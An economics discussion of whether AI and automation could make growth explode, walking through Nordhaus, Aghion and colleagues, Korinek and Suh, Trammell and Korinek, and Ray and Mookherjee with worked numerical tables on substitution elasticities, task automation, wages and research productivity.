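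If σ is below one, information capital's share of income falls to zero and growth per person stops. If σ is one, the growth rate is constant. If σ is above one, that share approaches one, output becomes proportional to AK, and the growth rate rises without limit.

The last result surprised Nordhaus so much that he ran a simulation to check whether it was a mistake or would matter only in the distant future. He assumes that the labour force is constant, A rises by 10 per cent a year and σ is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and, in his words, "goes off the charts after about 70 years". If machines improve more slowly, this takes much longer.

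He does not give the saving rate or the starting capital share. The economy in the first table, which has the same σ and improvement in machines, grows by 54 per cent a year in year 70 and by about 113 per cent in year 80, so ordinary assumptions roughly reproduce his timing.

Nordhaus calls this a singularity, which he defines in practice as growth above 20 per cent a year. By Aghion and colleagues' definition, it is a Type I explosion, like the one in an AK economy with a rising A.

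Nordhaus's claim that the return on capital falls to zero as growth accelerates does not follow from his model. Once the economy becomes AK, meaning that output is A times the capital stock, the return is A, which rises as machines improve. The difference matters because people would have little reason to save if the return fell to zero.

### Why the acceleration takes so long

The delay comes from how little machines can produce alone when σ is close to one.

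The capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ. If the share is one third, then

A = (1/3)^(1/ρ) × Y/K.

When σ is 1.25, ρ is 0.2 and 1/ρ is 5, so A is (1/3)^5, or 1/243, of today's output per unit of capital. With Y/K at one third, A is 1/729. Machines without workers would produce about 0.14 per cent of their value each year, while 5 per cent of the stock would wear out.

At the saving and depreciation rates used here, A must rise about 146-fold, to above 0.2, before capital can keep growing on its own. If A grows 10 per cent a year, this takes about 50 years.

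The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. All the figures are illustrative and none of them comes from Nordhaus.

| σ | Output of capital alone, as a fraction of today's Y/K | Rise in A needed | Years at 10% a year | Years at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1/177,000 | 106,000-fold | 116 | 579 |
| 1.25 | 1/243 | 146-fold | 50 | 249 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 5.4-fold | 17 | 84 |
| 5 | 1/3.9 | 2.4-fold | 9 | 43 |

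Raising σ from 1.1 to 2 shortens the wait at 10 per cent a year by about a century, but raising it from 2 to 5 shortens it by only eight more years. Beyond about 2, how fast machines improve matters more than how well they replace workers.

Growth starts to rise before the threshold, which is the date after which capital can sustain growth even if machines stop improving. With σ at 1.25, growth is already 14 per cent in year 40, but it still depends on machines continuing to improve. If A stopped rising in year 40, the shortage of workers would cause growth to fade to zero. If A stopped rising in year 60, growth would slow from 31 per cent to about 9 per cent and stay there. If A stopped rising in year 70, growth would settle at 33 per cent.

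The starting capital share has a large effect, because the calculation raises it to the fifth power when σ is 1.25. If capital earns 40 per cent of income at the start, A needs to rise 59-fold, which takes 41 years at 10 per cent a year. If it earns 20 per cent, A needs to rise 1,875-fold, which takes 75 years. Nordhaus counts only information capital, which earns a smaller share of income than all capital does, so his date for acceleration is later. The saving rate matters much less. Doubling it halves the required rise in A, which shortens the wait by only seven years at the same growth rate.

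Even perfect substitution does not remove the threshold entirely. If σ is infinite and capital earns a third of income, A is one third of Y/K, or one ninth, and must still rise 1.8-fold before capital can sustain growth. The AK example in the previous section began above the threshold because it set A at one third, which assumes that machines alone can produce as much as machines and workers now do together with the same capital. That assumption is reasonable if AI arrives as a single large jump in what machines can do, but the thresholds in the table are the better guide if existing machines improve gradually.

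Most estimates of σ are below one, and Nordhaus's is too close to one for him to tell whether it is above or below. AI that improves only capital would therefore probably have to raise σ as well as A to make growth accelerate. In these models, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would matter far more than any improvement in A with σ at 0.5, because it removes the ceiling on output.

### When consumers do the substituting

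Nordhaus also looks for an acceleration on the demand side, where σ measures how readily consumers switch between products. He imagines two products, information and handicrafts. Both use the same input, which grows at a fixed rate, but productivity rises quickly in information and slowly or not at all in handicrafts.

This is a version of an argument by the economist William Baumol. If consumers do not readily switch to information, they spend a growing share of their income on the product that is not getting cheaper, and total growth falls towards that sector's slower rate. Economists call this the cost disease. If consumers switch easily, spending moves to information and growth rises.

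But growth cannot rise without limit. Growth in consumption is an average of productivity growth in the two sectors, weighted by how much people spend on each, so it cannot exceed productivity growth in the faster sector. If productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, consumption growth can approach 10 per cent but never exceed it.

Getting there would also take a long time. With an elasticity of 1.25, Nordhaus calculates that the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts would rise by 2.5 per cent a year. Computers made up about 2 per cent of consumption in 2000, and that growth rate implies 2.6 per cent a decade later, close to what happened. At that pace, computers would take another century and a half to reach half of all spending.

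The supply-side model has no such limit because information capital helps make more information capital. In the demand-side model, nobody can invest the fast sector's output to expand either sector's inputs, so cheaper information raises consumption once and does not feed back into production.

This suggests that acceleration depends most on how easily machines replace workers in making machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy, which they credit to Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, where capital makes new capital without any labour, but consumption goods need both. Capital then grows as it does in an AK economy. If σ is one in the production of consumption goods, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. When A rises, growth in both capital and consumption accelerates, even though workers keep a constant share of income.

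If σ is below one for consumption goods, the supply of labour limits consumption however many machines there are. The economy could then build factories and robots at an accelerating rate while households noticed little change. Trammell and Korinek set aside the case of σ equal to one because nobody has reason to expect exactly that value. But the case still shows that an estimate of σ for the whole economy could miss an acceleration that begins in the industries that make machines.

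### Rising wages can change σ

So far we have assumed that σ is fixed. Trammell and Korinek also give an example in which economic growth changes σ without any improvement in robots.

Suppose engineers know how to build a robot that can do any worker's job, but the robot is expensive. Firms can invest in ordinary equipment, which workers use, or in robots, which replace them. Output is a Cobb–Douglas function of equipment and total labour, both human and robotic. Neutral productivity, Z, rises steadily.

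At first nobody builds robots, because workers are cheaper. The economy has a σ of one and grows at a constant rate. As output per worker rises, so do wages and the amount of equipment per worker, while the price of a robot stays the same. Firms start to build robots when

capital per worker > (α / (1 − α)) × price of a robot.

If α is one third, a robot is worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. For a $400,000 robot, the threshold would be $200,000 of equipment per worker.

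From then on, a firm that wants more labour can always build machines to do the work, so machines and workers are perfect substitutes in any further expansion. Output becomes proportional to a weighted sum of capital and labour, and growth accelerates if Z keeps rising. The same technology that produced constant growth for a century can therefore produce accelerating growth later.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably come eventually, provided that somebody can build a machine that does all the work at some finite price. If a few kinds of work remained that no machine could do at any price, wages for that work could rise indefinitely without making robots worthwhile, and labour would stay a bottleneck. Their example also assumes that robots can be built from output alone, without any scarce material.

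Past growth is weak evidence against this kind of acceleration. In the example, neither the growth rate nor workers' share of income changes before the first robot is worth building, although an observer could anticipate the change by comparing the price of robots with the wages of the workers they would replace.

### What happens to labour's share and to wages

Wages can rise while labour's share of output collapses. That share is wages multiplied by the number of workers and divided by output, so it falls when output grows faster than total wages.

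With L and B constant, the CES formula gives a simple rule:

growth rate of wages = growth rate of output / σ.

If σ is 0.5, wages grow twice as fast as output. In the economy with a ceiling, infinitely productive machines raise output by 50 per cent and wages by 125 per cent. All income then goes to workers, because they are the scarce input.

If σ is 1.25, wages grow 80 per cent as fast as output. After 40 years in the simulated economy, output is 25 times its starting level and wages are 13 times theirs, while labour's share has fallen from 67 to 35 per cent. In Nordhaus's own simulation, wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80, even though workers receive almost none of the income. If σ is 5, wages grow a fifth as fast as output. If σ is infinite, wages grow only if B does.

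Trammell and Korinek show that the pattern holds well beyond the CES formula. In any production function of the form F(AK, BL) with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to capital, more or better capital never lowers the average wage. They compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages are unchanged once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, people gain by specialising, and the existing workers' total wages rise, though some of those workers can still lose, particularly those with the same skills as the immigrants.

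The average wage can fall if better robots pull investment away from the equipment that people work with, as in the robot models of Sachs and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek show that this appears in the aggregate formula as a rise in A and a fall in B. Wages then rise only if technology improves fast enough in the firms that employ people. If equipment earns a third of those firms' income, their technology must improve more than half as fast as robots do.

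Averages also leave out differences between workers. Nordhaus considers an economy where machines replace unskilled workers perfectly and skilled workers imperfectly. Unskilled wages fall with the price of machines, and unskilled workers leave the labour market if they can live on income support instead. Skilled wages rise rapidly, although skilled workers' share of income still tends to zero.

He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once and whose skill was highly prized until adding machines arrived.

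Nordhaus then assumes the reverse, that computers replace doctors and teachers but not the people who plug in the equipment. Skilled workers give up their professions and compete for the remaining jobs, and everybody ends up doing similar work for similar pay. This makes pay much more equal than in the first case, but labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

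## What if only part of the work can be automated?

The elasticity σ treats all work as a single input, but firms automate work in pieces. A haulage firm might let software drive on motorways and still need people for loading and for narrow streets. Task-based models represent this by assuming that output requires many tasks, only some of which machines can do at any date.

Economists often start from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In the simple form that Aghion and colleagues present, a worker can produce one unit of any task, and a unit of capital can produce one unit of any automated task. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, so the economy has a Cobb–Douglas production function. The exponent on capital, α, is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If neutral productivity, Z, grows at rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1 − α).

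If Z grows by 1.2 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.8 per cent a year when machines do a third of the work, 2.4 per cent when they do half, and 12 per cent when they do nine tenths. Automating more of the work therefore makes growth accelerate even though the pace of discovery stays the same, and the economy approaches the AK case as α, the share of work done by machines, approaches one.

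People have been automating work for two centuries. On Zeira's assumptions, growth and capital's share of income should both have risen throughout, but in twentieth-century America neither did. Economists have changed the model in two ways to address this. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) assume that people invent new tasks while machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed but assume that the tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

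### Why automation acts like better workers

Aghion and colleagues set σ between tasks below one, so a shortage of any one task holds back all the others. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do. If the economy spreads its inputs evenly, each automated task gets K/β machines and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) workers. Putting these into the CES formula gives

Y = Z × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

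Collecting the terms in β turns this into the CES function of the earlier sections, Y = Z × [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with

A = (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and B = (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)).

When σ is 0.5, A is 1/β² and B is 1/(1 − β)². If automation spreads from 50 to 60 per cent of tasks, A falls from 4 to 2.8 and B rises from 4 to 6.25. Automation has made labour more productive and capital less so, even though the workers and machines themselves have not changed.

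Automating another task gives machines a new use, but it also spreads the existing stock of machines more thinly. When tasks are complements, the second effect is larger, because having plenty of machines in one task cannot make up for having few in another, so automation lowers A. When tasks are substitutes (σ above one), the first effect is larger and automation raises A.

An example economy has one unit of labour, four units of capital, σ = 0.5 and Z = 1. Only the share of tasks that machines can do changes.

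| Tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Capital's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4 | 36% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 58% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 80% | 1 |

Output rises with automation because there are more machines per automated task than workers per manual task. This advantage shrinks as more tasks are automated, and disappears when 80 per cent of them are. Wages rise at first, because workers share in the higher output, and then fall as workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

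### If automation stops

If β stays fixed while capital keeps accumulating, A and B are constant, and output has a ceiling because σ is below one. When σ is 0.5, output cannot exceed ZL/(1 − β)².

If machines do nine tenths of the tasks, output could reach 100 times what people would produce without machines. But the workers doing the last tenth still limit output, so growth from capital alone eventually stops. If Z keeps rising, output keeps growing, but only as fast as Z.

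A single wave of automation, however wide, therefore raises output a great deal but does not change the long-run growth rate. If σ equals one, as Zeira assumes, automating a larger share of the work instead raises the growth rate permanently.

### If automation never stops

If people automate a constant fraction, θ, of the remaining tasks each year, B grows at a rate of θ/(1 − σ). With θ at 1 per cent and σ at 0.5, B grows by 2 per cent a year. A approaches one and levels off. Uzawa's theorem requires this combination of a growing B and a constant A for steady growth.

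Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy with Z fixed, no tasks automated in year 0, and a pace of automation that makes B grow by 2 per cent a year. Growth settles at a constant rate. The share of tasks that machines do approaches 100 per cent, but capital's share of income rises from zero to only about a third. Workers earn the rest because the tasks they still do are the scarce ones.

Aghion and colleagues give the formula (s/(g + δ))^ρ for the limit of the capital share. The example economy in the first section saves 24 per cent of output (s), loses 6 per cent of its capital a year (δ) and has output growth of 2 per cent (g), so the limit is exactly one third when σ is 0.5.

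Because of Baumol's cost disease, an industry's output gets cheaper and its share of spending falls once machines take it over, as has happened in agriculture. The automated share of the economy stays at a third only because newly automated industries keep offsetting the decline of older ones.

This case may be the most useful for thinking about the past. Machines have taken over one job after another for two hundred years while growth stayed near 2 per cent, and the model reproduces that without any other kind of technical progress. But this requires people to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work each year, and nothing in the model explains why they would. Aghion and colleagues take that pace as given and say that economists do not know enough about automation to derive it.

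### If machines also get better

In the model so far, machines take on new tasks but never improve at old ones. Real machines do improve. Aghion and colleagues give the example of the plough, the tractor, the combine harvester and satellite guidance, each of which did an already automated job better than the one before.

Let q be the quality of machines, so that capital-augmenting technology becomes A = q × (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)). Better machines raise A and wider automation lowers it. If the two effects cancel, A stays constant and all net progress is labour-augmenting, so growth can be steady even though every advance was a better or more versatile machine. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, 2024) is built around this offset and uses it to explain, among other things, why computing has had a limited effect on the whole economy.

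Exact cancellation looks unlikely, as Aghion and colleagues say, although they point to work in which something similar is the efficient choice. It also becomes harder to maintain as automation proceeds. With σ at 0.5 and 1 per cent of the remaining tasks automated each year, spreading capital over more tasks lowers A by 2 per cent a year when machines do half the tasks, but by only 0.5 per cent a year when they do four fifths. Improvement in machines would have to slow to match for the two effects to keep cancelling.

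If machines improve faster than that, growth still does not accelerate. Effective capital becomes abundant, its share of income falls, and output grows as fast as B, which depends on how fast automation spreads. If machines improve more slowly, effective capital becomes the scarce input and its share rises. Jones and Tonetti calculated that A fell and B rose in the United States, which looks like this second case.

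### The case in which growth accelerates

The second simulation by Aghion and colleagues does produce acceleration, and capital's share of income stays constant throughout. Two forces act on that share. Automation raises it, and the accumulation of capital lowers it, because σ is below one. The forces balance when

growth rate of β = (1 − β) × (1 − σ) × growth rate of capital per worker.

Along such a path, with a constant labour force, output obeys

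growth rate of Y = growth rate of Z + β × growth rate of K.

The second term normally contains capital's share of income, which might be a third. Here it contains β, the share of tasks that machines do. β keeps rising, so each round of saving and investment adds more to the next, and growth speeds up.

In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, Z grows by 2 per cent a year. For 150 years, automation proceeds at the pace that keeps the capital share constant, and then it stops. Growth rises at an increasing rate until automation stops. They call this result perhaps surprising, since their first simulation might lead a reader to expect growth to slow when the capital share is constant.

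The next table applies their two formulas to the example economy, with σ at 0.5, a capital share of one third and half of the tasks automated in year 0. The figures are illustrative calculations, not values from their simulation. Rates are instantaneous, in per cent per year.

| Year | Tasks automated | Remaining tasks automated per year | Growth of output | Growth if automation stopped that year |
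|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 71% | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 94% | 5 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 17 | 36 | 13 |

Growth accelerates because the economy automates its remaining tasks more than thirty times as fast in year 150 as in year 0 (third column). The last column shows how much of the growth depends on this automation. Even the rates in that column would not last, because growth falls back towards Z's 2 per cent after automation stops.

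Z must also rise. As β approaches one, output per unit of capital becomes proportional to Z, so if Z were constant, the growth rate of capital would level off. When both conditions hold, the economy has a Type I explosion even though it never automates its last task and its workers always earn two thirds of income. A constant labour share therefore does not prove that growth will stay steady.

Aghion and colleagues end with a third simulation meant to resemble recent history. It alternates between thirty-year periods in which people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and thirty-year periods in which they automate nothing. Z grows by 0.4 per cent a year throughout. The simulated economy has periods of high capital share and slow growth, roughly as the United States did in the early twenty-first century. Aghion and colleagues call the resemblance superficial, and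 other settings produce a wide range of histories, so the simulation shows only that the model can accommodate the data.

They conclude that once machines both improve and spread, growth will usually not be balanced. The growth rate or capital's share of income tends to rise, and sometimes both do.

### When automation outruns the supply of machines

In the table with four units of capital per worker, output reached 5 when machines could do 80 per cent of tasks, and automating the rest would not raise it further. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) prove that, for any amount of capital per worker, there is a point beyond which automating more tasks adds nothing to output. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task a person can.

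The point comes when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L). Beyond it, the economy has too few machines to fill the automated tasks as generously as people fill the others, so some workers go back to tasks that machines could do. At that margin one more machine and one more worker are worth exactly the same. Output becomes

Y = Z(K + L),

the formula for perfect substitution, even though a fifth of the tasks are still closed to machines and the tasks remain strong complements. The threshold does not depend on σ between tasks. An economist who measured the elasticity between capital and labour just before the threshold would find a number below one, and just after it the number would be infinite.

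Crossing the threshold makes labour plentiful but does not immediately make the economy rich. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, full automation only doubles output when there is as much capital as labour, but raises it elevenfold when there is ten times as much capital as labour. The larger gains come later, from building more machines. The outcome therefore depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

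To study the race, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. They assume that the complexity of the tasks machines can do grows at a constant exponential rate, as computing power has. The outcome depends on how tasks are distributed along this scale. If there are always a few tasks too complex for machines, the economy automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the first simulation by Aghion and colleagues. If human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because brains have finite capacity, machines become able to do all of it at a definite date.

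The simulated economy starts with 61 per cent of tasks automated and workers earning 66 per cent of income. Z is fixed at 0.5, σ is 0.5, and a tenth of capital wears out each year. People plan ahead, with an impatience of 4 per cent and an η of 2. The simulation covers four scenarios.

In the "business as usual" scenario, 1 per cent of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, and output grows by about 2 per cent. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before every task is automated, and output growth settles at 18 per cent a year. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. The economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so labour stops being scarce once about 82 per cent of tasks are automated. If automation rises in a straight line from 61 to 100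 per cent over five years, it reaches that threshold in under three years, which is consistent with when wages collapse.

The fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that machines cannot yet do. Wages collapse as in the aggressive case, but the economy keeps building machines, and by around year 9 it has enough to make labour scarce again. Wages then recover and rise with output. An economy can thus behave like an AK economy for several years, but not permanently.

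Growth would rise to 18 per cent and stay there rather than keep accelerating, because Z is fixed. That rate also depends on people saving 56 per cent of output, the figure that Korinek and Suh's formula for the long-run saving rate gives with their settings. If people went on saving 24 per cent, capital would grow by 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 2 per cent a year, and full automation would leave long-run growth at about the business-as-usual rate.

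Faster automation raises growth only up to a limit. The figures below apply the same settings to their result for an economy where some tasks are always left unautomated. The calculation assumes that people save a constant 56 per cent of their income.

| Remaining tasks automated per year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages | Labour's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
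| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0 |
| 20% | 18% | 0 | 0 |

Below 9 per cent, the pace of automation limits growth. Above it, the pace at which the economy can build machines limits growth, and automating still faster only takes income from workers. In the fourth row wages rise for ever while labour's share vanishes. (The paper's statement of this case has the labour share going to one, which must be a slip, because wages there grow more slowly than output.)

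Wages would probably collapse less abruptly than they do in the model, because it simplifies the cost of automation. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power they need, but assume that once a machine can do a task, it does it as cheaply as any other task. If the hardest tasks needed far more expensive machines, firms would keep people in them for longer, and that decision would depend partly on wages.

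### When high wages make expensive machines pay

Economists have long suspected that expensive labour encourages firms to automate. Trammell and Korinek trace the idea back at least to H. J. Habakkuk's 1962 work. They credit the version in which machines can do every job to Robin Hanson and a 2023 paper by Sasaki.

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, hardware and software are at first so expensive that computers do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. As computers get cheaper, they do those jobs better, which raises wages by giving workers better tools. They also take over other jobs, which can lower wages. At first the better tools matter more, and wages rise with computer productivity. Later the takeover of jobs can matter more, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. The first version of this work, *Economic Growth Assuming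 Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), found that steady growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more.

Trammell and Korinek's robot model, in which firms start building robots once capital per worker passes a threshold, is a simplified version of Hanson's. Here θ stands for the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace. After the threshold, output per unit of capital is proportional to Z × θ^(1−α), so improvements in either general technology (Z) or robots (θ) can make growth accelerate. The wage is proportional to Z/θ^α. If α is one third, wages fall when θ grows more than three times as fast as Z.

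This result differs from Korinek and Suh's because their model includes some tasks that machines cannot do at any price, while in the robot model every task can be automated at a finite price. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour loses its scarcity when there is too little capital per worker, and building more machines restores it. In the robot model this happens when there is a lot of capital per worker, and building more machines never restores the scarcity.

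In a model where firms choose how much to automate, Acemoglu finds that a higher saving rate leads to more automation, which lowers the wage at first and later slows its growth. In older growth models, more saving instead raises wages by giving each worker more equipment.

Rising wages might also make automation accelerate, as the second simulation by Aghion and colleagues requires. Faster growth raises wages, higher wages make more expensive machines worth buying, and more automation raises growth again. Whether this loop continues depends on how much more each new machine costs than the last, and nobody knows what it would cost to automate tasks that no machine has ever done.

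### New tasks for people

The set of tasks people do has always changed as automation has advanced. There were no software testers or radiographers in 1850, and people who lost farm work moved into jobs that did not exist when their grandparents were born. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's growth model, which builds on this, researchers can work on automating existing tasks or on creating new versions of tasks in which people have the advantage. Automation lowers workers' share of income, and new tasks raise it.

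If researchers automate old tasks and invent new ones at the same pace, the fraction of tasks that machines do stays constant, and so can the growth rate and the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that markets push the economy towards this balance. Automation makes labour cheaper, which reduces the incentive to automate further and increases the incentive to invent new tasks for displaced workers. Growth then does not accelerate, however many old tasks machines take over.

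The balance fails if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, because the economy then ends up automating every task. Cheaper or more capable machines make this condition easier to meet. So the new-task argument does not rule out the AK economy, even if its assumptions hold.

Korinek and Suh reject the idea that innovation creates new tasks. A job looks new, they argue, only when described by its title. They break work into much smaller units, which they call atomistic tasks, such as reading a text, recognising an expression or deciding whether to try again. In their view, innovation recombines these units without adding to them. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to revise it, all of which people did long before AI. A machine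 that could do every unit could therefore also do any new job made up of them.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, question Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that new tasks favour people. An inventor could as easily create a task that suits robots from the start, or make people competitive again at an old one. When Ray and Mookherjee let technology improve people, robots and other machines with equal ease, they find that labour's share of income still goes to zero. Progress does not favour people in the long run, because growing capital makes improving machines at least as profitable as improving people.

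The recombination argument seems to me the stronger reply, but it works only if AI can do all of the small units. If there are even a few that machines can't do, such as being answerable for a decision, new jobs can be built around those few for as long as the gap lasts. The argument also ignores how long automation takes. A firm may need years to teach a machine a job that people can learn in a month, so if new jobs arrive quickly enough, people could always be working in the newest ones. For partial automation, then, new tasks are a good reason to expect steady growth to continue, but that reason weakens as fewer things remain that only people can do.

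### When machines only need to make machines

Capital can also sustain growth when machines can make more machines, even if they cannot do every other job. Ray and Mookherjee work out the exact condition.

In the model, every industry uses equipment and tasks, and either people or robots can perform the tasks. One industry makes equipment and another supplies robots. In the simplest example, the robot industry has an elasticity of one half between equipment and tasks, which was low enough to stop growth in the earlier sections. If the industry has as much equipment as it could ever use, each unit of task work yields two units of robot services. If one unit of robot services performs ν units of task work, then using it in the robot industry produces 2ν units of robot services.

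Robots can multiply without people only when ν is above one half, because they then produce more robot services than they use up. Ray and Mookherjee call this the self-replication condition. If it fails, nobody ever builds a robot, however cheap equipment becomes, growth eventually stops, and workers keep half of income. For other elasticities, with equal weights on equipment and tasks, ν must exceed 0.84 when σ is 0.2 and 0.06 when σ is 0.8. When σ is one or more, any robot that works at all meets the condition.

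Growth can last even if the elasticity between equipment and tasks is below one. It depends on whether robots can do the tasks in the industry that makes robots.

If the condition holds and some households are patient enough to keep saving, income per person grows without limit even though technology never improves. Every industry that keeps growing moves towards full automation. The economy grows like an AK economy with a fixed A, so growth does not accelerate, but it would if robots or equipment kept improving.

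The condition applies to the industries that make equipment and robots, and to their suppliers. Ray and Mookherjee show that income still grows without limit if some consumer goods always need people. Their examples are live music and hand-made pottery, though they note that a concert can have a larger audience and that a potter may need to do less and less for a pot to count as hand-made. The prices of these goods rise without limit relative to other goods. If buyers respond by switching to machine-made goods, labour's share of income goes to zero here too, though wages can still rise for ever.

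If every consumer good needs people to produce it, and σ is below one in that production, labour still limits consumption while factories and robots multiply. Trammell and Korinek compare the capital-goods case with a trend of recent decades, in which manufacturing has used more and more capital while demand for people in consumer services has stayed high.

How much the need for human labour limits consumption depends on what people want as they get richer. Ray and Mookherjee's result that labour's share of income vanishes assumes that rising incomes do not keep shifting spending towards goods that are hard to automate. They cite evidence that people with higher incomes do spend more on labour-intensive goods, but they think the shift would have to be unusually persistent to keep up with automation. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people will still want other people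 involved in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. If so, workers would keep a share of income, and the cost disease would slow the growth of consumption.

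## What keeps machines improving if AI does no research?

When machines do all the work, growth accelerates only as long as A keeps rising. The models so far assume that A rises by a constant percentage each year. If AI does no research, the improvement has to come from human researchers or from what firms learn as they produce. With human researchers, growth would probably accelerate slowly, and might take 70 years to rise from 5 to 10 per cent a year. In one recent model, learning from production could make output infinite at a finite date.

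### Human researchers

Suppose AI takes over production and the same number of people go on doing research. Whether they can keep raising A by 2 per cent a year depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Ideas have become harder to find in computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They find the same pattern in every other area they study.

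Semi-endogenous growth models describe this with the equation

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If it is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling A makes the next 1 per cent improvement eight times as hard. (In the previous section β meant the share of tasks that machines do.)

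With a constant number of researchers, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = g₀ × (A/A₀)^(−β),

where g₀ is the growth rate of A at the start. Multiplying both sides by βA^β shows that A^β rises by the same amount, βg₀A₀^β, every year. After t years, then,

A = A₀(1 + βg₀t)^(1/β).

A follows a power law. It rises without limit, but its growth rate, g₀/(1 + βg₀t), falls towards zero. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2024) argue that economists should pay more attention to paths like this, where the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to its own level. They show that a standard research model produces such paths when the population stops growing, and that the paths cover the whole range between exponential growth and stagnation.

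When technical progress fades, growth also fades in an economy that needs workers, but not in the AK economy. Output there grows at the growth rate of A plus sA − δ. The growth rate of A fades, but sA keeps rising because the level of A never stops rising. Growth therefore still accelerates without limit, in a Type I explosion, but slowly.

The table applies this to the AK example, with a saving rate of 25 per cent, depreciation of 5 per cent, an initial A of one third and g₀ of 2 per cent. It shows output growth in per cent per year. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

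| How fast ideas get harder to find | Year 0 | Year 35 | Year 70 | Year 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (A always rises 2% a year) | 5.3 | 14 | 31 | 134 |
| β = 0.2 | 5.3 | 13 | 25 | 73 |
| β = 1.5 | 5.3 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| β = 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

With β at 3, growth takes 70 years to rise from about 5 to 10 per cent a year. After those 70 years, output is 220 times its starting level, compared with 41,000 times if A had kept rising by 2 per cent a year and 10 times if A had not risen at all. Growth takes more than four centuries to reach 20 per cent a year.

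A lower saving rate could easily cancel such a slow acceleration. By year 70, A has risen by only 73 per cent, so a fall in the saving rate from 25 to 14 per cent would offset the whole effect of that rise on how fast capital accumulates.

### How hard are ideas to find?

According to Trammell and Korinek, Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about one third for the whole economy. If λ is one, β is 3, the bottom row of the table. But the estimate gives only the ratio, so the same data are consistent with every row. If λ is a half, β is 1.5. If extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another, both λ and β could be close to zero. A constant number of researchers could then raise A at a nearly constant rate, as some older growth theories assume.

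The ratio may also be too low for a workforce of constant size. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as research has employed a larger share of the population. Without this effect, they estimate the ratio at about three fifths, which implies a β of 1.7 if λ is one. Their estimate is probably the better one here, because average ability would not fall in this way if the research workforce stopped growing.

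Some technologies have been much easier to improve. The efficiency of chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce in semiconductor research, which gives a β of about 0.2 if λ is one. This estimate assumes that chip makers have not benefited from advances in other industries. But an economy that builds all its own machines also needs better steel mills, cranes and power stations, and nothing suggests that they can improve as easily as chips have.

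β matters even more when machines replace workers imperfectly. In Nordhaus's case, where σ is 1.25, A had to rise 146-fold before capital could sustain growth alone, which took 50 years at a constant 10 per cent a year. If A starts at that rate but researchers are constant in number, it takes about 85 years with a β of 0.2 and about ten million years with a β of 3. So if existing machines improve gradually, and ideas get harder to find as quickly as they seem to in the economy as a whole, Nordhaus's acceleration never arrives in practice. It needs AI to raise σ or A in a large jump.

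If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, A eventually grows by nλ/β per cent a year, so its growth is exponential again. But with λ/β at one third, research effort must grow by 6 per cent a year for A to grow by 2 per cent. The population can't grow that fast, and the share of people working in research can't rise for ever.

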